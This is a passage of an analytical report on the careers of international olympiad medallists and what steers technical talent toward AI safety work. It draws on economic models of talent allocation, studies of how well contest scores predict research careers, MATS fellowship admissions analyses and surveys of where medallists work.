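# Where exceptional technical talent goes, and what steers it toward AI safety work

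## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Exceptional technical talent means people in the far upper tail of measured ability in mathematics, science or programming. Researchers usually identify them, imperfectly, by medals at international olympiad contests for secondary-school students, chiefly the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO).

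A medallist leaving university can stay in academic research or join a trading firm that profits from predicting prices slightly better than its rivals. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recruit for the same skills to build their products and next models. Other teams, some inside those companies and some in non-profits, universities and government institutes, do AI safety work, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm. This report examines how people choose between these careers and what leads some of them to safety work. Pay is the obvious candidate, and prestige, early contact with a field, a good mentor, worry about AI and organised recruitment may matter too. These influences are hard to separate because several of them often affect the same person at once.

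### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work is research and engineering mainly meant to make AI systems more capable. Safety work is research, evaluation, engineering or policy work mainly meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Inside a lab, the two compete for resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, assumes that a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. This ten-to-one ratio doesn't cover staff, but it gives a sense of the proportions economists have in mind.

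The two kinds of work also differ in what counts as success. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. A score of 99.9 percent is an excellent result in mainstream research, but safety researchers have to worry about the remaining 0.1 percent.

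The number of people working on AI safety depends a good deal on how the field is defined, and there is no settled definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. On their definition, an auditor who looks for racial bias in hiring software does safety work. Many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and would exclude the auditor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, covers only technical research on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and so excludes policy work.

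Even with an agreed definition, some jobs are hard to place. For example, an engineer might train a chatbot on human feedback by adjusting the model to produce more of the kinds of answers people rate highly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list this among the techniques for preventing harm. But people like clever answers as well as harmless ones, so this work also improves the product.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the two overlap. It reduced the results of 26 chat models on a set of ability tests to one capability score per model, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on various safety tests. For two common tests of whether a model gives people the answers they prefer, the correlations were 79 and 62 percent, roughly as high as the average correlation between ordinary ability tests, which is about 68 percent. A better score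 on such a test is therefore poor evidence of safety progress, though the models are old by now and a correlation between test scores cannot show that the engineer's work does nothing for safety.

Forecasting is another awkward case. Predicting when models will acquire dangerous abilities gives governments and companies time to prepare. Yet one respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, worried that such work would also speed up advances with both harmful and beneficial uses, which could cancel the safety benefit. For example, understanding how ability grows with computing power is also useful to a lab's training team.

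If we sort these jobs by main aim, the engineer and the forecaster both do safety work as long as their main aim is to prevent harm. The drawback is that a job's effect can differ from its aim, and people disagree in particular about whether safety jobs at AI companies improve safety.

### Private reward and social value

Economists took up the allocation of talent in two papers written independently around 1990. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, started from the view that every society has ingenious people looking for ways to add to their wealth, power and prestige, but that the "rules of the game", meaning the payoffs to each activity, differ from place to place. A Roman of good standing could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or the proceeds of public office. Commerce could also make him rich, but it lowered his prestige, and freed slaves did much of it. Imperial China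 reserved its highest rewards for those who passed examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. In the Sung dynasty, the examinations were held every three years, and only several hundred people in the whole country passed each time.

Baumol thought such rules helped explain why Rome made so little practical use of its technology. He acknowledged that his historical cases fell far short of a formal test. His most important point for careers is that prestige is a payoff alongside money, so an occupation could pay well and still fail to attract able people.

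Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) models occupations in which a little more ability brings much more income. Suppose an entrepreneur has revenue of 10 and a wage bill of 6, and keeps 4. Someone twice as able, with the same staff and wage bill, has revenue of 20 and keeps 14. If both were employees, she would earn only twice as much. The most able people are therefore drawn to work where they can apply their ability on a large scale. Such work pays more when the market is large, when the organisation can grow without becoming much less efficient, and when contracts let people keep the value they add. Frontier AI seems to meet these conditions well, since one improvement in training can reach every user of a model.

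Some of the best-paid work mainly moves wealth from one person to another, which economists call rent seeking. If the most able people do this work, the model predicts slower growth, because the ability of the best entrepreneur sets the pace of technical progress. Few occupations are purely rent seeking. Murphy and colleagues judged, for example, that traders make prices more accurate, but that most of their income comes from people who trade less well.

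In the model, talent can also be misallocated without rent seeking. When there are two productive industries, the most able people crowd into the one where they can run larger firms, even though some of them would do more good in the other. They choose based on their own income, and nobody would pay them for the progress they would bring to the other industry.

Their evidence is suggestive at best. They compared economic growth between 1970 and 1985 in 91 countries with the shares of students enrolled in engineering and in law. An extra 10 percentage points of enrolment in engineering was associated with about 0.5 percentage points more growth a year. The same increase in law was associated with 0.3 points less, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Countries with many engineers also tended to invest more and educate more children. After controlling for investment,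 schooling and political stability, the engineering effect disappeared in the full sample, and about half of it remained among the 55 countries with large student populations. Enrolment figures also don't measure how able the students were, and the theory is about the most able.

The closer parallel to AI is the model with two productive industries, because capabilities work produces things that people want and pay for, and so is not rent seeking. A discovery that makes catastrophe less likely benefits everyone, including rival labs and people who never use AI, but its discoverer can charge hardly any of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that some safety advances serve a common interest but give little competitive edge. Competition probably widens this gap between public benefit and private reward. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that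 a fierce race gives companies reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and into fending off rivals.

Murphy and colleagues also held that talent goes where others can see and reward individual output, and it is difficult to credit anyone with preventing a disaster that did not happen. Some safety work pays for itself, however. Customers hesitate to use AI agents they cannot rely on, so a company that makes its agents more dependable can expect to sell more of them. The gap between private and social value is likely to be widest for research on dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

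### How a person chooses

In the simplest model of career choice, a person adds the pay for each job on offer to the value, in money, that she puts on everything else about the job, and takes the job with the highest total. Heckman (2023), in *Overview*, writes the same idea as the return from each option minus its cost, and notes that people may regret their choices afterwards. "Everything else" here includes interesting problems, respected colleagues and the belief that the work reduces a danger. The model takes the offers as given, which is a limitation when there are more applicants than places.

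Pay depends on who is doing the job. The Roy model, from a 1951 article about people choosing between hunting and fishing, describes workers who have more than one skill but can sell only one at a time. Suppose Ana could earn $400,000 in trading and $250,000 in research, while Ben could earn $150,000 in trading and $200,000 in research. If money is all they care about, Ana becomes a trader and Ben a researcher, although Ana is the better researcher. Their choices depend on comparative advantage, the size of a person's edge in one field relative to the other.

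Ana would lose $150,000 by moving from trading to research, and Ben would lose $50,000 by moving from research to trading. An outsider who saw only their salaries would conclude that trading pays $200,000 more than research, which is true for neither of them.

Whether a field gets its best potential workers depends on how widely pay varies and how strongly skills in different fields are correlated. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) works out the conditions when skills follow a bell curve. Suppose (log) pay varies twice as much between people in trading as in research. If the correlation between the two skills is below one half, each field attracts people who are better than average at its own work. If it is above one half, trading attracts the people who are good at both, and those who go into research are, as a group, below average even at research.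 *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) shows that most of the Roy model's main implications hold for a wider family of skill distributions.

Some people fear that finance, or a well-funded AI lab, drains talent from other fields. *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street?* (Shu, 2016) explains that the most innovative graduates would go into finance if it paid more for the skills of innovation than science and engineering do. To attract them, an employer has to pay more for those particular skills, not just pay well on average, and the extra pay has to outweigh whatever else those graduates value.

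Economists price that "whatever else" with the compensating differential, the difference in pay that makes a worker indifferent between a job she likes more and one she likes less. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who noticed that public hangmen earned extra for their unpleasant task. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, gives the standard formula:

Z = C\* − C₀, where U(C\*, 1) = U(C₀, 0)

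Here U is the person's satisfaction, which depends on how much she can spend and which job she has (0 for the one she likes more, 1 for the one she likes less). C₀ is what she can spend in job 0, and C\* is what she would need in job 1 to be equally satisfied. If a safety researcher on $200,000 would need $350,000 to be just as happy at a trading firm, her Z is $150,000. She leaves if the firm offers a premium above $150,000 and stays if it offers less.

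Z differs from person to person, and we can infer it from the market pay gap only for someone on the verge of switching. Most people who are in the job they prefer would stay even if it paid much less. A small rise in safety salaries would therefore move only people who were already close to indifferent, and comparing average salaries cannot show how many of them there are.

Z is hard to estimate credibly from pay data, and Lavetti (2023) describes the persistent problems in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*. Able people can earn more in any job, and they tend to give up some of that extra pay for more pleasant work. In a wage survey, pleasant jobs can therefore look better paid than unpleasant ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

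Barriers to entry also make pay gaps hard to interpret. In an early study of professional incomes, Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found that American physicians earned about 32 percent more than dentists. They attributed most of the excess over a normal difference to the medical profession's limits on entry. Similarly, one would have to know how many of a safety non-profit's staff a frontier lab would hire before treating the pay gap between the two organizations as money the staff give up out of conviction.

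### Telling causes apart

The same difficulty arises for every influence on careers, because the people exposed to it are rarely a random sample. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who entered rather than from what happened to them afterwards. If half the graduates of a safety fellowship (a funded, mentored research placement lasting weeks or months) go on to safety jobs, that may be because the fellowship admitted people who already wanted such jobs.

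Measuring what the fellowship changed requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done without it. The fellowship made a large difference for a student who would otherwise have gone into trading, and a small one for a student who would have joined the same safety team a year later. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single person, so researchers look for a comparison group to estimate it.

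One way to find such a group is to use a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it. Contestants who score a point apart are much alike, so if their careers diverge sharply at the cut-off, crossing it is the likely cause. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018) compared IMO contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one, and found no evidence that the medal itself improved their later performance in mathematics. A fellowship that scores its applicants could run the same comparison at its admission cut-off. This would help it estimate its effect on borderline candidates, but would reveal rather little about its effect on outstanding ones, who were never close to rejection.

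## How well early test results identify exceptional researchers

Agarwal and Gaulé made their comparison at the medal cut-offs as part of a larger study of how well a teenager's contest score predicts a career in mathematics. This question matters for AI safety because fellowships and employers often have to judge applicants who have done little research. Contest results are one of the few early signs of ability that recruiters can compare across countries.

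### Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they work on six problems worth seven points each. Slightly fewer than half win a medal, and about 8 percent win gold. Agarwal and Gaulé searched two databases of mathematicians for the later doctorates, publications and citations of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22 percent had earned a PhD in mathematics.

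After adjusting for country and contest year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations. A ten-point difference corresponds to roughly 30 percent more publications and 57 percent more citations. This is partly because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. But among the 1,023 contestants with a mathematics PhD, each extra point was still associated with 2 percent more publications and 4 percent more citations. A weaker link remained among people who had competed in the same year and then attended the same graduate school, so admission to better departments doesn't fully explain the pattern. Points on the two hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the other four.

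A contestant's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. When two contestants are ten points apart, the lower scorer can easily have the more successful career. The score is more informative about very rare achievements. Former IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals, the most prestigious award in mathematics, between 1994 and 2018. Agarwal and Gaulé calculate that a gold medallist with a mathematics PhD was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top-ten programme.

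That multiple is uncertain because it is based on only 145 gold medallists, and the whole sample of contestants includes only about ten Fields Medallists. It also excludes gold medallists who never took a mathematics PhD. Only people aged 40 or under can win the Fields Medal, so it favours those who develop early, as school contests do.

### What the medal itself adds

High scorers might do well later because a medal looks good on a CV or gives a teenager the confidence to continue. Comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs addresses this. In 2000, for example, a gold medal required 30 points, silver 21 and bronze 11. Contestants cannot aim to score just above a cut-off, because nobody knows the cut-offs during the contest.

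Leaving out the adjustments for country and year, the regression is:

y = α + βA + δ₁D + δ₂AD

y is a later outcome, such as (log) publications. D is the contestant's score minus the cut-off, and A is 1 for contestants at or above the cut-off and 0 for those below it. The two δ terms fit a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off. β is the jump between the lines at the cut-off, which is the effect of getting the medal, or a better medal.

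The finding of no medal effect rests on estimates that pool the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs. The estimated effects (β) on earning a mathematics PhD, earning a PhD from a top-ten school, publications and citations were all imprecise but generally close to zero. Gold medallists with more points also went on to achieve more than those with fewer, although they had received the same medal.

The medal therefore probably explains little of the link between scores and careers as a credential, though it may help a little. The score may reflect training as well as inborn ability, since national teams hold training camps. Agarwal and Gaulé use "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whether it comes from nature or practice. The comparison also can't show how competing at the IMO affects someone, because everyone in it competed.

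Recognition may matter more at lower levels of competition. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) cites a study of Brazil's olympiad for public schools, which found that an honourable mention raised the confidence of winners and their schoolmates. In *A few shockingly linear graphs*, the contest blogger vEnhance (2018) pointed out that the IMO data end before online contest training took off, and was unsure whether newer data would show a stronger or weaker link.

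### Equal scores, unequal careers

A score predicts less for people who have few chances to use their ability. In a revised version of the study, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found that contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. In the 2018 version, they were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD, a gap about as large as the effect of scoring 15 points lower. The gap was larger among people with higher scores.

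Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed more than once, so they had probably had less training. This is limited evidence against explaining the gap by heavier coaching in poorer countries, which would make the same score reflect less ability. Nearly all of the gap seems to appear before the PhD. Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to take a PhD at home and no more likely to take one abroad, and weak mathematics departments at home account for part of the difference. Among those who did get a PhD, the remaining differences in output were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

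Recruiters who judge applicants for research jobs by their publications will overlook people from poorer countries whose contest scores show they are just as able.

Contests also miss some able students. Fewer than 10 percent of IMO contestants have been women, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and in parts of Africa few students can enter a contest. Other able students dislike competing or don't want to spend time preparing. So although a high score is good evidence of ability, not having one is little evidence of a lack of ability.

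### Olympiad medallists and science prizes

To look beyond mathematics publications and Fields Medals, Agarwal, Gaulé and Jiang (2025) matched the medallists of five olympiads (mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology) with the winners of major science prizes. The latest version of *Finding Young Einsteins* reports that medallists win 10 percent of the world's most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. About 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize, 60 times the rate for MIT alumni.

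These figures are higher than those in the 2024 version, in which medallists won 5 percent of prizes and did so at 10 times the rate of top-university graduates. One in 56 IMO gold medallists, or 1.8 percent, had won a prize. That version counted 126 awards, chosen by Wikipedia page views, and 2,124 prizes from 2010 to 2023. The newer version refers to the "most prestigious" prizes rather than "major" ones, so a shorter and more selective list probably explains some of the increase. Olympiad medallists are most overrepresented among winners of the top prizes, so their share should rise as the list narrows.

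But dropping prizes from a list cannot increase the number of gold medallists who have won one. To get from 1.8 to 3 percent, the newer version must also have included different prizes or years, or counted medallists differently. Researchers have many prizes to choose from. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened roughly 2,700 international prizes and ranked the top 99 using expert ratings, prize money, news coverage and other measures. They found that half of the top prizes were first awarded after 1980. The exact share therefore matters less than the large gap between medallists and graduates of top universities, which appears in both versions.

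The 2024 version counted olympiad contestants up to 2003 but university students who enrolled up to 2009, so the youngest students had had less time to win anything. This probably widened the gap a little in the olympiads' favor, but not nearly enough to produce a tenfold difference.

The average also combines olympiads with very different results. In the 2024 version, IMO gold medallists won prizes at about 70 times the rate of graduates of ten leading universities. Gold medallists in informatics, the olympiad closest to AI work, won them at about 17 times the graduates' rate. The informatics figure is based on only ten prizes, and science prizes are a poor measure of success for people who go into industry, as many programmers do. Physics medals had at most a weak link with prizes, and chemistry and biology medals had no detectable link.

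It isn't clear why mathematics contests predict so well. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the problems may test abilities that matter throughout science. Another possibility is that mathematics contests attract more competitors, since they have a longer history and need only pen and paper. A medal won against more competitors would be a stronger sign of ability, whatever the subject.

### Predicting success in a safety fellowship

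The most detailed evidence on selection in AI safety comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with about 100 mentors. MATS (2026) studied its own admissions in 31 short analyses. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For experimental research, MATS combined the grades into one score, weighting research skills at 50 percent, technical skills at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. Roughly 600 applicants went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. MATS then made about 120 offers.

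During the programme, mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how well application data predicted the average of these ratings in three earlier cohorts. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (R-squared). MATS summarises this as about a quarter at most, though one cohort was higher.

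These figures are probably too high. When a regression has k predictors and n people, R-squared averages about k/(n − 1) even if the predictors are random numbers. The first cohort had about five predictors and 57 fellows, so chance would give about 0.09. The other two had about nine predictors each, and chance would give roughly 0.14 and 0.17. For these two cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores, including one for the applicant's publication record, and those scores may have had some real predictive value.

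The ratings are also a rough measure. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation across the four ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments tends to give high marks for everything else. No application form could predict the part of a rating that depends on the mentor's temperament or on whether the project happened to work.

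### Why correlations shrink among people already selected

MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. This weakens the correlation between application data and ratings, a problem known as restriction of range. Suppose a programme admits people purely by test score. Its fellows will all have high scores, and the small differences between them will predict little, even if the test separates good researchers from bad ones among all applicants.

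For a test with a straight-line relation to performance, the correlation among those admitted is:

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and a programme takes the top 120 of 2,200, u is about 0.38. A correlation of 0.6 among all applicants then falls to 0.27 among those admitted, so a test that explains 36 percent of the variation among applicants explains only 7 percent among those admitted. MATS found an R-squared of about that size in its first cohort, and we can't tell from such a result whether the application data were uninformative or very useful.

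Correlations have fallen in this way in real cases. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) describes a Swedish driving test with two parts. The correlation between the parts was less than half as large among people who had passed the first part as among everyone who took both. The same article cites a psychology programme that collected scores on the GRE, a test for entry to American graduate schools, but did not use them for admission. Those scores correlated with later course performance at 0.55 to 0.70, much higher than is usual in programmes that select on them.

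*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) explains that when a programme weighs several criteria, someone admitted despite a low test score probably has another strength to make up for it, while someone with a high score may have been admitted despite a weakness. The two groups can then do equally well, which makes the test look useless.

Among MATS applicants for experimental research, application scores predicted mentors' rankings less well when the pool was limited to those who reached the mentors. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compared applicants whom at least one mentor ranked with applicants whom no mentor ranked. The ranked applicant had the higher score in 82 percent of pairs among all applicants and 68 percent among those who reached the mentors, where chance would give 50 percent. Some of the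 drop arises because low scorers never reached a mentor and so could not be ranked, which inflates the first figure.

The problem has probably grown as MATS has become more selective. Its acceptance rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The remedy is to admit some people regardless of their scores, but this uses up scarce places. An effective altruism group at Yale found that its interview scores did not predict how engaged its fellows became, and then admitted everyone it interviewed. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* notes that this would allow the group to test the scores on everyone interviewed, not just those who scored well.

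### Contest skill and safety research

Unlike researchers, IMO contestants know that a solution exists. They have four and a half hours for three problems, and they work alone without access to the literature. Researchers also have to form hypotheses and choose which problems to work on. Safety researchers, who have to rule out failures, may have no answer to check against.

Some contests are closer to research, such as the Science Talent Search, an American competition in which secondary-school students submit their own research projects. The mathematician John Pardon, an alumnus of the competition interviewed in Society for Science's *Conversations with Maya* (2026), won a Fields Medal in 2026. Two of the other three medallists that year, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, 2026).

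The main evidence that olympiads measure more than quick work on artificial puzzles comes from career data, where scores predict citations even among people with PhDs. The skill also seems to carry over to other subjects. In the 2024 version of the prize study, IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics contestants won in any field. But the IMO is older than the other two contests, so more of its contestants have had time to win a prize.

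The MATS analyses do not use olympiad scores. The closest substitute is CodeSignal, a timed coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that, in three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. Among those admitted, the correlations between CodeSignal scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. MATS considers this significant evidence against using the test as part of an applicant's score.

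That conclusion is too strong. High scores helped people get in, so fellows with low scores had probably shown other strengths, which could hide a real link between coding and research. A comparison from summer 2026 is more favourable to the test. MATS sent mentors 14 applicants chosen solely for their coding scores, and the mentors ranked five of them. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through in the usual way. The numbers are tiny, and a ranking shows that a mentor wanted someone, not that the person did good research.

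A practical test of research engineering gave no clear answer either. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly set some applicants a five-hour task, and 87 completed it. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's overall score and the results. For the mathematics grade, the correlation was −0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so restriction of range is severe here too.

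Mathematics makes up 7 percent of MATS's overall score, but MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* found that the weights that best predict mentors' choices would give it about 23 percent. How much mentors favor mathematics depends heavily on the type of research, as MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* shows. In interpretability, which studies how models work internally, a one-standard-deviation rise in the mathematics grade roughly tripled an applicant's odds of a ranking, with the other grades held equal. It made little difference for tests of dangerous capabilities or methods of overseeing AI systems. Mentors may be wrong about what their research needs, but a mathematics medal is likely to help an applicant most in interpretability.

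Judging which research is worth doing seems to be a separate skill. MATS asked 393 applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that results on this exercise had almost no correlation (0.03) with overall application scores, but predicted mentors' choices about as well as those scores did. Mentors ranked 47 percent of the applicants who exceeded expectations on the exercise and 12 percent of those who fell below expectations. Olympiads don't test this skill, because the organisers choose the problems.

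## Where top performers in science competitions end up

Several people have searched the internet to find out what olympiad medallists do for a living. They all found that the largest share work in academia, followed by software and then finance. None recorded who works on AI safety. The closest figure is a count of medallists at two frontier labs, which doesn't show what those people work on.

### IMO medallists of 1986 to 2005

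The most thorough search, reported in Yuret's *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* (2024), covers the 2,785 people who won an IMO medal between 1986 and 2005. Yuret searched university pages, LinkedIn, national team websites, news sites and social media, in local languages and under variant spellings, and by mid-2023 had found current occupations for 84 percent of them. An earlier dataset by Agarwal and colleagues, which relied largely on academic pages and LinkedIn, had occupations for only 55 percent of medallists. By searching more widely, Yuret also found a significantly higher rate of emigration.

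Of the 2,785 medallists, 1,689 (61 percent) had earned a PhD. Most stayed close to their contest subject, with 70 percent of the PhDs in mathematics and 17 percent in computer science or electronic engineering. Almost every PhD leaves some trace online, so Yuret probably missed few of them. The share rises to 70 percent among the 2,422 people whose education Yuret could at least partly establish, but that group excludes many people who probably have no PhD.

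Of the medallists, 1,080 worked in academia, including 788 in mathematics departments and 116 in computer science departments. Yuret identified the occupations of roughly 1,260 of the other 1,705 (74 percent). Over half of these worked in computing, for example as software engineers or data scientists, and nearly a quarter worked in economics, business or finance. Another 7 percent were in other sciences and engineering, including medicine, and 4 percent were in fields such as music, law and politics. The rest had jobs related to mathematics, such as teaching it or training olympiad teams.

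Google employed 91 medallists, by far the most of any company. Microsoft employed 27, Meta 17, and the investment firms Citadel and D. E. Shaw 15 and 13. No other company employed more than ten. Together, these five firms employed 163 medallists, about 13 percent of the non-academics whose jobs Yuret found, so most medallists in industry were spread across many employers.

About 440 medallists have no known occupation. Academics make up 39 percent of all medallists if none of these people is an academic, 46 percent if they resemble the medallists Yuret found, and 55 percent if they are all academics. The true figure is probably close to 39 percent, because academics are easy to find through university staff lists and their papers.

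The missing people distort the figures for other jobs in less predictable ways. Yuret points out that a software engineer at a global company is easier to find than a lawyer in domestic courts, who may leave no trace, so the computing share is probably too high. The finance share could be too low. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, part of a series on the blog xquant, reports that medallists who join the secretive hedge fund Renaissance Technologies tend to disappear from the internet soon afterwards. Some of Yuret's matches may also be wrong, since a successful person with the same name and age is easier to find than a medallist with no online presence.

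Careers also differ by country. More than 80 percent of Iranian and Romanian medallists earned a PhD, compared with fewer than half of Bulgarians. Among medallists whose location Yuret knew, 46 percent lived abroad, over half of them in the United States. Fewer than 20 percent of Czech medallists had emigrated, but more than 70 percent of Slovaks had, although they were a single country until 1993. A sample that misses one country's medallists can therefore misrepresent medallists as a whole.

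### Das's tracing of three olympiads

This problem affects the largest tracing effort so far. In April 2026 Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, posted results for about 18,000 medallists of the IMO, IOI and IPhO over the past 25 years. 听雨 (2026) reports in *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that Das built a web crawler with AI and gathered the data through the search service Exa. He traced about half of the medallists.

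His summary, reposted on the Chinese platform Weibo in *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么?* (美国创业者, 2026), gives the share in each career among those who had graduated. The table shows these shares beside Yuret's figures. The percentages for Yuret's non-academic jobs are approximate because they are calculated from the phrases "over half" and "nearly a quarter".

| Career | IMO medallists 1986–2005, everyone | IMO medallists 1986–2005, occupation found | IMO, IOI and IPhO medallists of the past 25 years, traced graduates |
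|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 39% | 46% | 36% |
| Computing or software | at least 22% | at least 26% | 22% |
| Finance (with business and economics in the first two columns) | about 11% | about 13% | 12% |
| Founders | no separate figure | no separate figure | 5% |
| Other | about 11% | about 13% | 26% |
| Not found | 16% | left out | left out |

The columns describe quite different people. Yuret's medallists were mostly between 36 and 55 in 2023, so nearly all had settled into a career. Das's oldest medallists are in their early forties, and his youngest are still students. Someone who counts as an academic at 28 may be at a trading firm by 35. Das also included programmers and physicists, who may choose differently from mathematicians, and he observed everyone three years later, after a period of rapid growth at AI companies. Any of these differences could explain the lower academic share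 in his data, so we cannot conclude that medallists are moving away from academia.

Das's result also depends more on the medallists he could not trace. If none of them were academics, the academic share would be about 18 percent rather than 36. The researcher Kareem Carr objected that people who did well are easier to trace than people with ordinary or disappointing careers. According to 听雨, Das accepted this but thought that correcting for it would not change the overall direction of the findings.

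How much the untraced medallists matter depends on the finding. Das reported that medallists were 1,500 times as likely as the average person to become billionaires. Billionaires are easy to find, so his count of about ten is probably nearly complete. Even dividing by all 18,000 medallists instead of the traced half would only halve the rate. Missing half the medallists is a much more serious problem when estimating the share with ordinary jobs in industry.

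China has won the IMO team ranking more often than any other country, yet few Chinese medallists appear in the data. Das acknowledged that Chinese names were very hard to trace. A user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu separately looked up members of the Chinese and American IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. Of the 43 Chinese team members in this count, 39 took a PhD and 20 held academic posts. Seven had gone to quantitative trading firms, five to technology companies and three into coaching school contests.

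On these figures, 47 percent of the Chinese team members became academics, which suggests that a full count of Chinese medallists would raise Das's academic share. But eleven contests with six places each make 66 places, so unless many members competed more than once, this count also leaves people out, and academics are again the easiest to find. Chinese team members are also an unusually strong group, even among medallists.

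In the Zhihu count, all the Chinese team members who went into trading did so after a PhD, while Americans who left academia usually went straight from a first degree to technology or finance. An employer or fellowship that recruits only PhD graduates would therefore reach most of these Chinese medallists and miss many of the Americans.

### Fewer gold medallists are taking PhDs

The xquant series, which looks at IMO gold medallists year by year, found that 75 to 95 percent of those from the late 1990s went on to a PhD, compared with 60 to 80 percent of those from the early 2010s. That is a fall of about one percentage point a year. The decline also seems to appear when the series combines its figures with Yuret's data on gold medallists, which go back further.

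The wide ranges are partly noise, because only a few dozen people win gold each year. With 45 gold medallists and a true PhD share of 80 percent, chance alone would often move the observed share ten points up or down. A decline over 15 years is stronger evidence of a real change than the difference between any two years.

Part of the decline may also come from how people are traced. A 1997 gold medallist who became a professor has a university page, but one who became a programmer may never have put the medal on a public profile. Younger programmers are more likely to have a LinkedIn profile that mentions their medals. Non-academics would then be missing more often from the early years, which would make the early PhD share look too high. The series does not show how large this effect is.

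The blogger's best guess is that jobs in technology and finance have become more attractive. Another possible explanation is that a PhD used to be a route into the United States, and more medallists now move there as undergraduates. That explanation doesn't fit the blogger's data, in which medallists who took a first degree in the United States were as likely to do a PhD as those who studied elsewhere. PhD places may also have become harder to get.

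The share of gold medallists enrolling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rose from zero in the mid-1990s to nearly half. Some are Chinese students who transfer from Peking University after two years. *Where have the international math olympiad gold medalists ended up* cites another writer's report that many Chinese medallists joined AI researcher Kaiming He's lab after he moved to MIT in 2024.

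Trading firms actively recruit from this group. One reader of the xquant series had competed in three olympiads above national level and owned eight Jane Street T-shirts. eFinancialCareers, a finance news site, quotes Citadel's head of campus recruiting as saying that 20 to 30 of the firm's interns in a typical year have competed in olympiads. Yuret found only 15 medallists from twenty years of contests at Citadel.

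These two figures measure different things, since most olympiad contestants do not win medals and not every intern returns as an employee. But they suggest that a count of medallists now in mid-career is weak evidence of which firms are attracting the current generation.

The same caution applies to AI labs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the five companies with more than ten of Yuret's medallists in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI was one of the top four employers in the xquant data on gold medallists, according to *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*.

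AI companies also use medallists they don't employ. The same instalment describes advertisements for IMO medallists to write proofs that AI models could learn from, for up to $65 an hour. When OpenAI tested a model on the 2025 IMO problems, three former medallists graded each proof. Someone who writes proofs for a lab on weekends contributes to capabilities work but would appear in Das's data under another employer.

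### Winners of American contests

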